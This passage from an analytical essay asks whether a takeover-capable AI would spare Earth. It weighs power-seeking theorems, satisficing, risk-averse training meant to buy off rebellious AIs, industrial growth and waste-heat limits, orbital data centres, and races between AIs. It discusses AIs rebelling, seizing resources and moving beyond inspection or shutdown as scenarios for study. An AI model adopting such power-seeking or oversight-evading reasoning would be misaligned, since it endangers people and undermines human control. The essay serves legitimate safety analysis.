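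They seem right about this, and they admit that the mathematics is easy. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that extra energy always has a use. Their result for the toy world requires at least as many 0s outside the unvalued region as there are cells inside it, so the agent has plenty of work left to do. If every cell elsewhere were already a 1, the agent would gain nothing by burning the region. Adding more regions wouldn't necessarily protect the unvalued one, because they would bring new 0s as well as new energy. Similarly, outer space would give an AI both more resources and more places to use them, so Tipler's argument would work only for an AI that runs out of things to do.

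The model also simplifies by assuming that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, that the agent can always find the best plan, and that it values only the final state, so it has no reason to hurry. A participant in the forum discussion *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven* wanted to know how sensitive the result was to changes in the toy model, but expected similar results across a wide class of such models.

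Alexander Turner and colleagues took another approach in 2021. They studied power, which Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines as "the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a detailed account of their theorems. An agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each one, with later rewards counting for less. Its power in a state *s* is

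Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − reward(s)]

where *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward from the best plan that starts in *s*, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. *E* is the average over the rewards that the agent might have. Subtracting reward(*s*) leaves out the reward for already being in *s*, so that only the agent's influence on the future counts.

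Turner and colleagues study what holds for "most" goals by taking any assignment of rewards and shuffling the rewards among the states. They prove that under most shuffles a state with more options gives at least as much power as one with fewer, and that keeping options open tends to be the best choice. An agent can never leave the shutdown state, so most shuffles favour avoiding it. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

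### Usefulness and motive

Thorstad objects that usefulness alone doesn't show what an agent will do. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To predict catastrophe, one must show that many AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. In terms of the condition above, a positive gain isn't enough to predict what the agent will do; we also need to know *c* and *v*.

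He also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by shuffling their rewards. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 has a shuffled counterpart with the two values swapped. But the person is hardly lucky not to be a robber, and an AI trained on reasonably good examples may not need luck to avoid terrible values either.

In another example, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting method implies that most reward functions favour going there. So either there is an easy way to make AIs harmless, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents do. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second conclusion. The Dreamland argument resembles the hope that a superintelligence will disappear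 into space because there is so much more to do there. But an agent must give up everything else to enter Dreamland, whereas an AI that goes to space can keep mining Earth.

Thorstad's objections seem strong against the claim that almost any superintelligence would be dangerous. They are weaker against the reply to the argument from space, because that reply assumes the AI is indifferent. Thorstad gives reasons to doubt that indifferent AIs will exist, but he doesn't show that such an AI would spare Earth.

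The philosopher Dmitri Gallow criticises the idea of convergence itself in *Instrumental Divergence*. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Gallow points out that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful, since an ability that an agent has without giving anything up can never be a disadvantage. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humans might close some options, for instance because there would be fewer agents to interact with.

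An AI that was unsure what it might later want could have a reason to spare Earth for now, even if it didn't care about people, because a living planet is much harder to restore than to destroy. If the AI had a sharply curved goal, even a slight reason might outweigh the value of Earth's sunlight. But detailed records and a few samples may be enough to satisfy it, so the argument is stronger for preserving something from Earth than for preserving eight billion people.

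Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much of the convergence claim still holds. He imagines an agent with random goals, meaning that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it prefers. The agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes). It is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers every lottery the second does and some others too. If the first widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney thinks general-purpose resources such as energy might widen the range in this way, though he says this involves quite a bit of idealisation.

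He also proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what a random agent will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25% and leave the rest at about 8% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will choose the first position, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that likes only one will choose the second, because the first would give its favourite at most an 11% chance. Which position gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

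Tarsney finds instrumental convergence most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Such power would tempt most of them unless they could already expect something very good without it, or seeking it required a large sacrifice. This supports the fear of a takeover better than the fear that Earth would lose its sunlight afterwards, because an AI that already had the rest of the solar system would gain very little power from Earth. On Tarsney's assumptions, it would still take Earth if doing so had no downside, but a small downside or contrary preference might be enough to stop it.

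Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. Sunlight is different, because light that a collector absorbs can't also reach a field.

### Training an AI to want less

Developers might try to give AIs sharply curved goals on purpose. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, proposes training AIs to approximate the formula

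u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where *w* is the AI's wealth and α controls how fast extra wealth loses its value. This goal is bounded but always rising, and it flattens much more sharply than the one in the table. With wealth in dollars and α at 0.01, an AI that has a million dollars values the next one at about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁵ of the maximum.

The proposal is meant to let people pay misaligned AIs not to rebel. Suppose an AI with α at 0.01 thinks a rebellion would have a 50% chance of success and people would be 51% likely to honour a promised payment. A payment of about $394 would then be enough to make it cooperate, even if a successful rebellion would win it the universe. If α were ten thousand times smaller, the payment would have to be about $3.94 million.

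This works only while the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win a rebellion. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that an AI almost certain of success would still rebel, and presents the proposal mainly as a way to make deals with earlier, weaker systems. If a risk-averse AI did take over, almost any wish to preserve Earth would outweigh its desire for the planet's sunlight. Without any such wish, the formula would still favour taking Earth, but by a margin too small for any real machine to compute. Trained AIs would follow the formula only loosely, so what such an AI did with Earth would probably depend on habits that the formula doesn't describe.

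### Having enough

The satiable AI in the table gains nothing from Earth's sunlight, but only because it has already reached its threshold. Below that threshold, it would gain as much from each extra watt as a linear AI would.

An AI that needs less isn't always safer. An AI that needed one gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, could get it without displacing anyone. An AI that needed 10¹⁷ watts could in principle get them by covering a little over half of Earth with collectors, and if that were easier than building in orbit, it might never go to space. An AI that needed a whole star's output would have to go to space. It could then spare Earth, but only if it hadn't already wrecked the planet before leaving. The argument from space therefore works best for an AI that wants a great deal, but not everything, and turns to Earth last.

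Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that an AI that could be satisfied might still need a solar system or a galaxy, and might see humans as competitors for it. They add that extracting Earth's resources would be the most direct way to get those in space, so the AI might ruin Earth at the start even if its goal didn't require doing so.

They also doubt that many AIs could ever be satisfied. People want only so much oxygen, they write, but many people would keep improving the world for as long as it was easy, so their preferences as a whole have no limit. Similarly, an AI with many limited preferences would still have a use for everything if even one of its preferences were unlimited.

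If an AI's goal is a sum and one part always rises with resources, then so does the total. But this assumes that at least one part always rises. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this becomes more likely as an AI's goals become more complicated, which is plausible. More complicated goals are also more likely to include some preference about humans or Earth, but the two possibilities don't simply cancel out, because almost any open-ended goal can use more energy, while few require living people on a habitable planet. One unlimited preference is therefore enough for an AI to place some value on Earth, but that doesn't show it would value Earth more stripped than intact.

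They also argue that an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could keep using energy to make sure the car really was red. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* mentions an equally modest AI, which wants only to keep a single button pressed. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter likewise worries about AIs that complete a task and then use up the world's resources to be more certain that they measured the result correctly.

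This argument assumes that an AI can always use more resources to become more certain. Suppose that each check of the car has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If a hundred checks all indicate that the car is red, the chance that all of them are wrong is 10⁻²⁰⁰, and a hundred checks use almost no resources. Any serious doubts that remain would be of another kind, such as whether all the AI's cameras share a flaw. Better instruments might help with that, but it is hard to see why the last half-billionth of the Sun's light would. The argument also assumes that the AI values every increase in certainty, however small. An AI that counted 99.9% confidence as success would have no reason to continue after reaching it.

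The need for defence is a stronger argument. If the AI wanted the car to stay red until the end of time, it might worry about aliens who could arrive millions of years from now. Since it couldn't know how powerful they would be, it could never be sure it had prepared enough. This argument applies to any goal that requires something to last forever, but not to a goal that is complete once the car has been red for a day.

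### Would a satisficer stay one?

A developer could also try to build a *satisficer*, an agent that carries out any plan whose expected result passes a set threshold, rather than a *maximiser*, which looks for the best result it can get. Herbert Simon suggested satisficers in 1956.

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that satisficing, or accepting any outcome that is good enough, is unstable. A satisficer could build a maximiser, because that plan would also meet its threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this "a surefire way to satisfice". For an AI that tries to minimise its own effort, the easiest option might be to hand the work to an AI that doesn't.

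This shows only that a satisficer might build a maximiser. Whether it would depends largely on how it chooses among the plans that meet its standard. If it picks the easiest one, it could well delegate a task as hard as curing a disease to a powerful helper. For a simple task like painting a car, doing the work itself would be easier than designing a new mind. The danger is therefore greatest with the ambitious projects that people would most want a superintelligence to undertake.

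The objection applies to satisficers, not to every AI with a limited goal. An AI that looks for the best way to achieve a satiable goal would want any successor to share that goal, because one with other aims might neglect it. *Risk-Averse AIs* similarly claims that the preferences it recommends seem stable when an AI reflects on them.

Yudkowsky also gives a simpler reason to expect ambitious AIs. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. That seems right, but a company could also profit from an AI that works hard until the job is done and then stops, so commercial pressure doesn't clearly favour AIs that always want more. His better point is that several developers may build superintelligences. Earth would be safe on these grounds only if every one of those systems were content with a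 limited share.

Telmo Menezes reaches the opposite conclusion in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*. He argues that a superintelligence designed by humans will find a way to rewrite its own goal, give itself a perfect score, and then do nothing. His example is an AI that gets 100 points for solving a sliding-block puzzle and loses one for each move. It can score 98 by solving the puzzle in two moves, or it can change the scoring rule so that every position is worth infinitely many points.

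Menezes assumes that the AI cares about the score itself. If it instead wants the blocks in order, changing the rule achieves nothing, and it would have a reason to leave the rule alone, according to Omohundro's argument that AIs will preserve their goals. Even in Menezes's account, an AI remains dangerous until it is capable enough to rewrite its goal, and before then it might start an evolutionary process that produces AIs that seek their own survival.

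### Goals limited in place or time

An AI's goals might concern only a certain place or period. Yudkowsky thinks this unlikely, because a goal that covers everything the AI can represent is simpler than one with limits on space, time and effort. He expects that if training produced a hundred haphazard preferences, at least one would have no such limits. But training may not favour goals that are simple in this sense, and a system that learned mainly from short, local tasks might acquire short-term, local goals.

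A goal tied to a place doesn't necessarily draw an AI away from Earth. An AI that cared only about what happened on Mars could still use Earth for supplies. One that cared about Earth itself would stay, however many resources there were elsewhere. In a comment under Soares's post, Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Earth is all of what such an AI wants, rather than half a billionth of it. Such a goal is more plausible than it may sound, since today's developers train AIs on the affairs of one planet. An AI with a local goal would have more reason to leave Earth alone if the goal concerned somewhere else and the AI could achieve it with the resources there.

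Deadlines also make distant resources less useful. An AI that had to finish within an hour couldn't build anything in space and probably couldn't do much to Earth. Given several years, it might do enormous damage to Earth but still be far from reaching other stars. An impatient AI would favor nearby resources even without a deadline. If it valued everything 5% less for each year of waiting, resources that took a century to reach would keep only 0.6% of their value, and those that took a thousand years would be worth practically nothing. The 20 billion reachable galaxies would hardly count, so Earth would make up a much larger share of the value available to the AI.

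Impatience could therefore complicate the plan to make AIs risk-averse. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that such training made models more likely to prefer immediate rewards, and warns against relying on the training for safety until researchers understand the connection. A risk-averse and impatient AI might accept a small payment, but it would also have more reason to use the nearest resources.

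## Growth models and launch costs: would Earth be used first?

Even a patient AI would have to start with Earth, because the chip factories, mines and launch sites it would need to reach space are all here. A sceptic could accept this and still hope that the AI would use Earth lightly and soon move on. That hope depends on how much industry the planet can hold before it becomes unlivable, and on whether the machines would leave before that point.

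### The climb out of Earth's gravity

Carrying a kilogram away from a planet or moon for good takes at least ½*v*² of energy, where *v* is the escape speed at the surface. Earth's escape speed is 11.2 km/s, so the minimum is about 63 megajoules (MJ). The Moon's is 2.4 km/s, which gives about 3 MJ. An AI that wanted a large mass of rock or metal in space would therefore need about twenty times as much energy to get it from Earth as from the Moon, and almost none to get it from a small asteroid.

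But 63 MJ is only about 17 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than $2 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. It is also less than the energy needed to make some of the things an AI might launch. Making a kilogram of aluminium takes 76 MJ, according to *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, a technical post by the physicist Damon Binder. Launching a kilogram into orbit now costs roughly $1,500, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, so nearly all of the price must come from the rockets and the work of flying them. A superintelligence with robot labour could presumably reduce that cost a great deal.

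Binder's post also describes a thin-film solar panel that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and turns a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. Above the atmosphere, each square metre would produce about 340 watts, so in five hours it would generate the minimum energy needed to lift itself out of Earth's gravity. Rockets use many times the minimum, and a panel designed to lie in a field would need changes to survive in space. Even if launching it took twenty times the minimum, the panel would generate that much energy in about four days. Gravity gives an AI a reason to prefer lunar rock, but it would do little to deter the AI from using Earth's minerals.

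Earth's main advantage over the Moon is its industry. Binder's model of the American economy has 402 industries that buy from one another, and a self-sufficient colony would need to reproduce a large part of that network. It would probably make heavy, simple things such as girders first and keep importing chips, which are light and very hard to make. Earth's factories could therefore remain valuable to an AI long after it no longer needed Earth's mines.

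In these early years, the AI might be able to buy what it needed instead of seizing it. Companies already build data centres and power stations for AI as fast as they can, and people would keep selling the AI land, fuel and machines as long as the price was good. Much of the early damage to Earth could come from ordinary business growing very fast.

### Hotz's thousand years

In a 2023 YouTube debate with George Hotz, Yudkowsky explained how an AI might use people's atoms for something else. Hotz replied that he would fight back, with other humans and AI on his side, and that an AI would pick an easier target such as Jupiter. He accepted that AIs might come for people after building a Dyson sphere and taking the other planets, but he expected that to take about 1,000 years and said it was a problem for future generations. He was therefore arguing that AIs would reach Earth last, which is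 a weaker claim than that they would spare it.

Jupiter is an odd choice for an easy target, because its escape speed is almost 60 km/s. Removing a kilogram takes about 1,770 MJ, 28 times as much as on Earth, and most of the material would be hydrogen and helium. Jupiter's moons, Mercury and Mars are better candidates. A participant in the online discussion of the debate tried to check the timescale using those bodies, the Moon and the asteroid belt, which the participant said contain 1.44 × 10²⁴ kg in total, compared with the 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of material humanity uses today. The participant calculated that robots would need 649 years to use it all if they doubled their equipment every five years.

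The inputs are reasonable, but the answer is wrong. The number of doublings is

log₂(1.44 × 10²⁴ / 1.1 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 30.3

At five years each, the roughly 30 doublings would take about 150 years. For them to take 649 years, the equipment would have to double about every 21 years, which is close to the growth rate of today's world economy, so the participant may have used the wrong rate. The machines would use up all these worlds in 30 years if they doubled every year, and in about 600 years if they doubled every twenty.

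For the other worlds to last Hotz's 1,000 years, the economy would have to double every 33 years, which is slower than it grows now. But Hotz expects much faster growth. In a post as geohot the day after the debate, *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he wrote that machines double about ten times faster than the economy does, and that an economy doubling every two years "sounds awesome". With two-year doublings, the other worlds would last about 60 years. Adding all of Jupiter would allow only ten more doublings, or another 20 years.

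Exponential growth also gives little warning. After twenty of the thirty doublings, the machines would have used less than a thousandth of the material, and the last doubling would use half of it. Yudkowsky made a similar objection during the debate, telling Hotz that this isn't how an exponential works.

The point about fighting back is stronger, because an AI has a reason to avoid targets that resist, and it would meet no resistance on Jupiter. But human resistance would be most effective while the AI was weak, and a weak AI could not reach other planets. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would act against humans first, because they could build a rival to it. Hotz's argument also assumes that people would know they were under attack. They might well fight robots that came for their homes, but they would find it much harder to fight gradual warming from factories that many of them owned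 or worked in.

### How fast a machine economy could grow

The result of the growth calculation depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates it from data on existing industry. Binder assumes that AI can do all human work, including physical work through robots, but that nobody invents any other new technology.

In today's economy, building more factories soon becomes pointless because nobody is available to work in them. If factories can also make the workers, the economy can put all its output into copying itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could expand. Binder applies his method to US government data from 2017 on what each industry buys from every other and what equipment each one owns. He finds that output could double roughly every year,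 or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

Growth would be slower than this at first, because today's economy has few robots and mostly makes things that don't help to build more of them. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. The yearly doubling also assumes that the economy reinvests everything, whereas people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months. But an AI that wants as many resources as possible would have reason to reinvest everything, so yearly doubling is more realistic for such an AI than for a country with voters.

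Binder complains that most economists avoid his question by denying that AI will ever do all human work. Both sides of this debate already accept that it could, since a superintelligence that couldn't run a factory couldn't exploit resources on Earth or in space. His estimate may still be too high if some tasks remain hard to automate, though he argues that human workers freed from every other job could do those. It may also be much too low for a superintelligence, because it leaves out everything one might invent.

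Part 4 of his technical series looks at what better energy technology would allow. If a power system takes a time τ to produce the energy that went into building it, then it can't double faster than

τ × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 τ

Solar power built with today's methods has a payback time of about 1.6 years by Binder's measure, so it couldn't double in less than about 1.1 years. But most of a modern solar panel's mass is there to help it survive outdoors for decades. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* describes a system that has to last only one year, with plastic film that rolls out over the ground and iron-air batteries that store energy for the night. With 1,000 km of power lines, its energy payback time is about ten days. Once the factories and construction delays are included, it could double in about 16 days, and similar designs take between ten days and a month.

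Nobody has built such a system, and some of its parts are not yet used on a large scale. Binder also warns that robots and chips have longer supply chains than power and could slow the whole economy's growth. But if he is right about the panels, an energy shortage would not stop an economy from doubling every few months.

### Earth's heat limit

Like a Dyson swarm, Earth can shed waste heat only by radiating it into space. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) studies what this means for planets where energy use keeps growing exponentially, up to the point where they lose their liquid water. Humanity now uses about 18 trillion watts by the count in *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, or roughly 20 trillion. (Ord's figure of 12 trillion is lower, but the difference is less than one doubling.)

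Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Starting from 20 trillion watts, energy use would reach 1% of that after about six doublings and equal all of it after about thirteen. A simple estimate of the warming uses the rule that radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature. If *f* is the waste heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight, and Earth's average surface temperature is now 288 K, then

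warming ≈ 288 × ((1 + *f*)^¼ − 1) kelvin

This gives about 0.7 °C of warming if waste heat equals 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, 7 °C at 10% and 54 °C at 100%. The real figures would probably be higher, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. At 1%, waste heat is 2.4 watts per square metre, over half the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, so it could eventually warm the planet by nearly 2 °C.

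The table compares these limits with how long it would take to use up the other worlds in the sum above. It assumes that energy and materials grow together, and it counts time from the start of fast growth.

| What the economy reaches | Doublings | One-year doubling | Five-year doubling | Twenty-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat at 1% of absorbed sunlight | 6 | 6 years | 30 years | 120 years |
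| Solar panels over all of Earth's land | 8 | 8 years | 41 years | 165 years |
| Waste heat at 10% | 9 | 9 years | 46 years | 185 years |
| Waste heat at 100% | 13 | 13 years | 63 years | 250 years |
| All the material in the Moon, Mars, Mercury, Jupiter's moons and the asteroids | 30 | 30 years | 150 years | 600 years |

An economy that stays on Earth overheats the planet long before it could have used up those other worlds, whatever its doubling time. This undermines Hotz's reassurance even if growth is slow. The physics blog Do the Math calculates that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would match the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years. Energy use grows tenfold each century at that rate, so it would take less than 400 years for the waste heat to equal all the sunlight Earth absorbs, well within Hotz's thousand years.

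Heat is also a good reason to expect an AI to leave. Power use would have to double about 44 times to go from 20 trillion watts to the full output of the Sun, and Earth can support only about 13 of those doublings. An AI that wanted to keep growing would have to do nearly all of its growing elsewhere.

But the limit is much stricter for people than for machines. Warming of 7 °C or more would ruin harvests and make large regions dangerously hot, while factories and computers could keep running with better cooling. Even at an average of 69 °C, which the formula gives when waste heat equals absorbed sunlight, an AI could run much of its equipment if it designed it for those conditions. Between the ninth and thirteenth doublings, Earth could therefore still be a good industrial site even though the heat would be killing crops and people.

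Solar power on the ground avoids much of this problem because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, though dark panels on bright desert sand do add some heat. But it takes up land. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* estimates that covering all of Earth's land with its thin panels would yield about 6,000 trillion watts, 300 times what humanity uses now. Energy use would reach that level after only about eight doublings, and the panels would leave no room for farms or forests. Copper might stop the build-out earlier, unless the AI found more or used a substitute. By the post's figures, the system would need all the world's known copper resources by the time it covered a little over a quarter of the land.

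An AI could move its industry away before any of this happened, but the move would take time. If industry in space began at a millionth of the size of Earth's and doubled just as fast, it would still be a millionth of the size when Earth reached the heat limit. If growth on Earth then stopped, industry in space would need twenty more doublings to catch up. The AI could shorten this by launching more equipment, and industry in space might well grow faster, since solar panels there can stay in constant sunlight. But Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme for building a Dyson swarm out of Mercury takes about three decades, and if industry on Earth doubled every year, it would reach the heat limit in less than half that time.

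In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano writes that industrial by-products wrecking Earth's climate are "much more important than the dyson sphere" as a threat, and easier to believe. The arithmetic supports this, because waste heat would become dangerous dozens of industrial doublings before a Dyson swarm was complete. His guess that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by about a month fits the arithmetic less well. An AI that held Earth's waste heat to 1% of absorbed sunlight, instead of letting it reach 100%, would give up nearly seven doublings of industry on Earth. That could delay it by up to six or seven years if industry doubled every year, or up to three and a half months if it doubled every 16 days. His guess therefore fits better if the economy doubles every few days or shifts its growth into space early.

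### Fuel in the ground and in the forests

Binder's yearly doubling relies partly on fossil fuels. Without them, and at today's production costs, he expects the economy to take closer to two years to double. He says oil would run short fairly soon, but the climate would limit the burning of coal and gas long before supplies did. That limit applies only if whoever runs the economy cares about the climate, and an AI that didn't could accept the warming in exchange for faster growth.

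*The AI industrial explosion, part 4* puts known reserves of coal, oil and gas at about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, and all resources at 7,500 billion tonnes or more. If fuel use doubled every year from humanity's present level, the larger amount would last roughly eight years. Forethought also tentatively suggests that the pressure to grow fast might lead to heavy use of oil and gas on Earth and so delay the move into space. An AI that already had Binder's ten-day panels would have little need for coal, so it would have the most reason to burn it in the first few years, before it had anything better.

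Soares has argued that an AI would burn the living world for the same reason. He estimated from memory that it holds about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight, and published biomass figures roughly support this. In a widely used 2018 census of life on Earth, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo put the carbon in living plants at about 450 billion tonnes. Dry plant matter is about half carbon and releases about 19 MJ per kilogram when it burns. Averaged over Earth's land area, the energy in living plants is roughly 1.1 × 10⁸ joules per square metre, or six to seven times a day's sunlight at a sunny site.

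Harvesting the biosphere for energy would give a real head start to an AI with today's power supply, but the advantage shrinks as the AI grows. A solar grid covering all of Earth's land would produce the same amount of energy in 33 days. Christiano calls the gain from harvesting the biosphere a rounding error compared with the delay from keeping Earth livable.

Plants would also be a poor fuel for an AI that needed energy quickly. They are wet and spread thinly over the continents, whereas coal lies in thick seams and already has mines and railways. Known fossil fuel reserves hold more than twice as much carbon as all living plants, and total fossil fuel resources hold at least sixteen times as much. Advanced nanotechnology that could consume plants directly would change this, since it could start almost anywhere and grow very fast. Without it, an AI looking for stored energy would probably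 use coal first. Soares's numbers are about right, but forests seem more likely to die from the heat or be cleared for solar panels than to be used as fuel.

### Data centres in orbit

Companies have begun to plan computing in space, which gives some early evidence about when it makes sense for machines to leave Earth. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to put its AI chips on satellites that orbit along the line between day and night, where they would be in sunlight almost all the time. In early 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. SpaceX also owns xAI, so the same company would build the rockets and train the AI. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has twelve working satellites and has run one of Alibaba's language models in orbit.

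The attraction is energy. Forethought, which gathers these plans and assesses them independently, finds that a solar panel in such an orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Whether that makes up for the cost of getting it there depends mostly on the launch price:

| Launch price per kilogram | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| about $1,500 | Roughly today's cost |
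| about $250 | Solar power in orbit costs the same as off-grid power on the ground |
| about $100 | A whole data centre in orbit could compete with an optimistic build-out on the ground |
| about $50 | Power in orbit is cheaper than any source now available on the ground |

Google's threshold of $200 per kilogram falls within this range. Harper (2026) argues in *The $200/kg Threshold* that at roughly this price, launch costs alone no longer rule out space, but the costs of power, cooling, radiation and communications still could. The consultancy Bain takes a broadly similar view. Its *Orbital data centers beyond the grid* estimates that orbital data centres now cost about 50% more per kilowatt than comparable ones on the ground and could gain the advantage by the mid-2030s.

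Elon Musk has claimed that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Forethought thinks a meaningful share of computing is unlikely to be in orbit before 2030 unless AI transforms the economy first, but finds it credible that space could house most new data centres at some point in the 2030s. The outcome depends almost entirely on whether Starship, SpaceX's large new rocket, becomes as reusable as the company's smaller Falcon.

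Experts disagree about how hard it would be to cool data centres in orbit. The International Space Station's cooling system radiates about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought calculates that carbon-fibre panels with the right coating, running at a higher temperature, could radiate 170 to 360 watts per kilogram. Cooling would then make up only 2–5% of the total cost, less than on the ground. The consultancy BCG still lists cooling and maintenance in orbit as the main bottlenecks. Both could be right, because Forethought is describing what the materials allow, and nobody has yet flown such a radiator at data-centre scale.

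Maintenance may be the harder problem. On the ground, a technician replaces a dead chip in minutes, but in orbit the chip stays dead and wastes the power and cooling built for it. If about 9% of chips fail each year, as Forethought assumes, operators would have to launch nearly 40% more supporting hardware over five years to compensate. Robots might eventually make the repairs, and a superintelligence would presumably design better robots.

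These plans partly support the argument from space, because they show that machines could have good economic reasons to move off Earth within a decade or two, sooner than many people would have guessed. But every planned satellite would carry chips made on Earth and leave on a rocket built on Earth. Forethought thinks that chip production, rather than launch, may become the main limit. A million data-centre satellites would therefore increase the demand on Earth's mines and factories. They would reduce that demand only if factories in space could build the next million.

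### A passing phase?

Ugo Bardi's essay *The Limits to AIs*, written with the chatbot Claude, starts from the biologist Georgii Gause's principle that two species cannot live indefinitely on the same limited resource. AIs need land for solar panels and people need land for crops, so people could lose out. But Bardi argues that the competition is temporary because sunlight is so much more plentiful in space. He compares the eventual boundary between AIs and people to a treeline, the height on a mountain above which trees give way to grass.

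On his account, AIs would keep some panels and mines in the sunny deserts. People would have the 30–40% of ice-free land that is cloudy, snowy or forested, where solar panels do badly. He concedes that people wouldn't keep their present way of life. AIs would have mined most of what was left in the ground, and humanity would shrink, recycle the ruins of its cities and perhaps return to farming.

The treeline comparison shows the weakness of the argument, because trees can't live above the treeline, while a solar panel under cloudy skies still works and only produces less. Binder's design takes ten days to generate the energy used to make it. A panel that yielded half as much would take about twenty, so a growing machine economy would have little reason to stop there. Bardi accepts that AIs could cover these regions too, but he relies on minerals being scarce enough that AIs would save them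 for the best sites, including those in space. Scarce minerals would also give the AIs a reason to keep digging on Earth. He estimates that a panel in space is effectively ten to fifteen times better than one on the ground, which is about three times Forethought's estimate, so he probably overstates how strongly space would attract them.

Competing with AIs for the same land could drive people extinct even if the AIs moved on after only twenty years. Bardi's own example is the Neanderthals, who he says disappeared because their way of life overlapped too much with that of our ancestors, which could happen without anyone planning it. He also says AIs may have a reason to look after the climate, because they might want to trade for organic compounds that living cells make better than machines can. That could help, but only if machines don't learn to make those compounds first.

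In *My thoughts on AI safety*, the economist and blogger Noah Smith (2025) writes that he isn't very afraid of a superintelligence destroying humanity but wants to reduce the risk anyway. He suggests shortening the dangerous phase by speeding up the development of space, where robots and computers cope far better than people do, so that humans and AIs have less to compete over (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*).

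In the earlier example of industry in space, suppose people had already built off-world industry to a thousandth of the size of Earth's, instead of a millionth, by the time fast growth began. An AI that stopped growing on Earth at the heat limit would then need to double its space industry ten times, instead of twenty, to match Earth's. If that industry doubled every year, this would save the AI a decade. An AI that cared slightly about people would give up less by sparing Earth, so it would be more likely to do so.

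For an indifferent AI, though, cheaper access to space only changes the order in which it takes resources. It might overheat Earth later, but it could also build a Dyson swarm sooner. Smith's proposal also has a safety drawback, because an AI running in orbit would be harder to inspect or switch off, and Forethought notes that developers might exploit legal uncertainty about who regulates computing there. The proposal seems worth pursuing as a supplement to making AIs care about people. To achieve Smith's aim, it would have to include mines and factories on the Moon, because satellites built on Earth add to the competition.

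### Races between AIs

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI can choose its own pace. If several AIs compete, each may be unable to slow down for Earth's sake, even if it would like to. Going a few days faster can give one AI a much larger share of resources, though it hardly changes what the AIs can eventually reach as a group. Christiano thinks this competition is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

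Suppose that two AIs control equal amounts of industry and both double it every *T* days. If one pauses for *d* days to protect Earth while the other keeps growing, the share of the one that paused falls from a half to

1 / (1 + 2^(*d*/*T*))

If one of two equal rivals pauses its growth for a month, its share falls to 49% with yearly doublings, 33% with monthly doublings, and 11% with ten-day doublings. Together, the two would lose about one part in 66 billion of the reachable universe from a month's delay. Binder similarly notes that a country with a two-year lead has four times the production if economies double every year. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, a summary of an interview with him, adds that competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back from fast growth.

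A race also changes which resources matter. An AI fighting a rival this year has little use for a mine on Mercury that will start producing in five years. It needs the power stations, chips and fuel that already exist, and it might want them as much to keep them from the rival as to use them. Earth would then be worth far more to the AI than the planet's half-billionth of the Sun's light suggests.

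Soares replies that he doesn't expect long struggles over resources, because a single AI could probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. The winner of such a short race could then set its own pace, but that would help Earth only if it wanted to slow down and hadn't already done too much damage. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, models a race without such a winner, in which colonists spread between the stars. Because nothing can travel faster than light, latecomers cannot overtake the leaders, and the colonists at the frontier will be those that moved outward fastest. Colonists that use up local resources to launch the next ships will outrun those that stay to conserve them.

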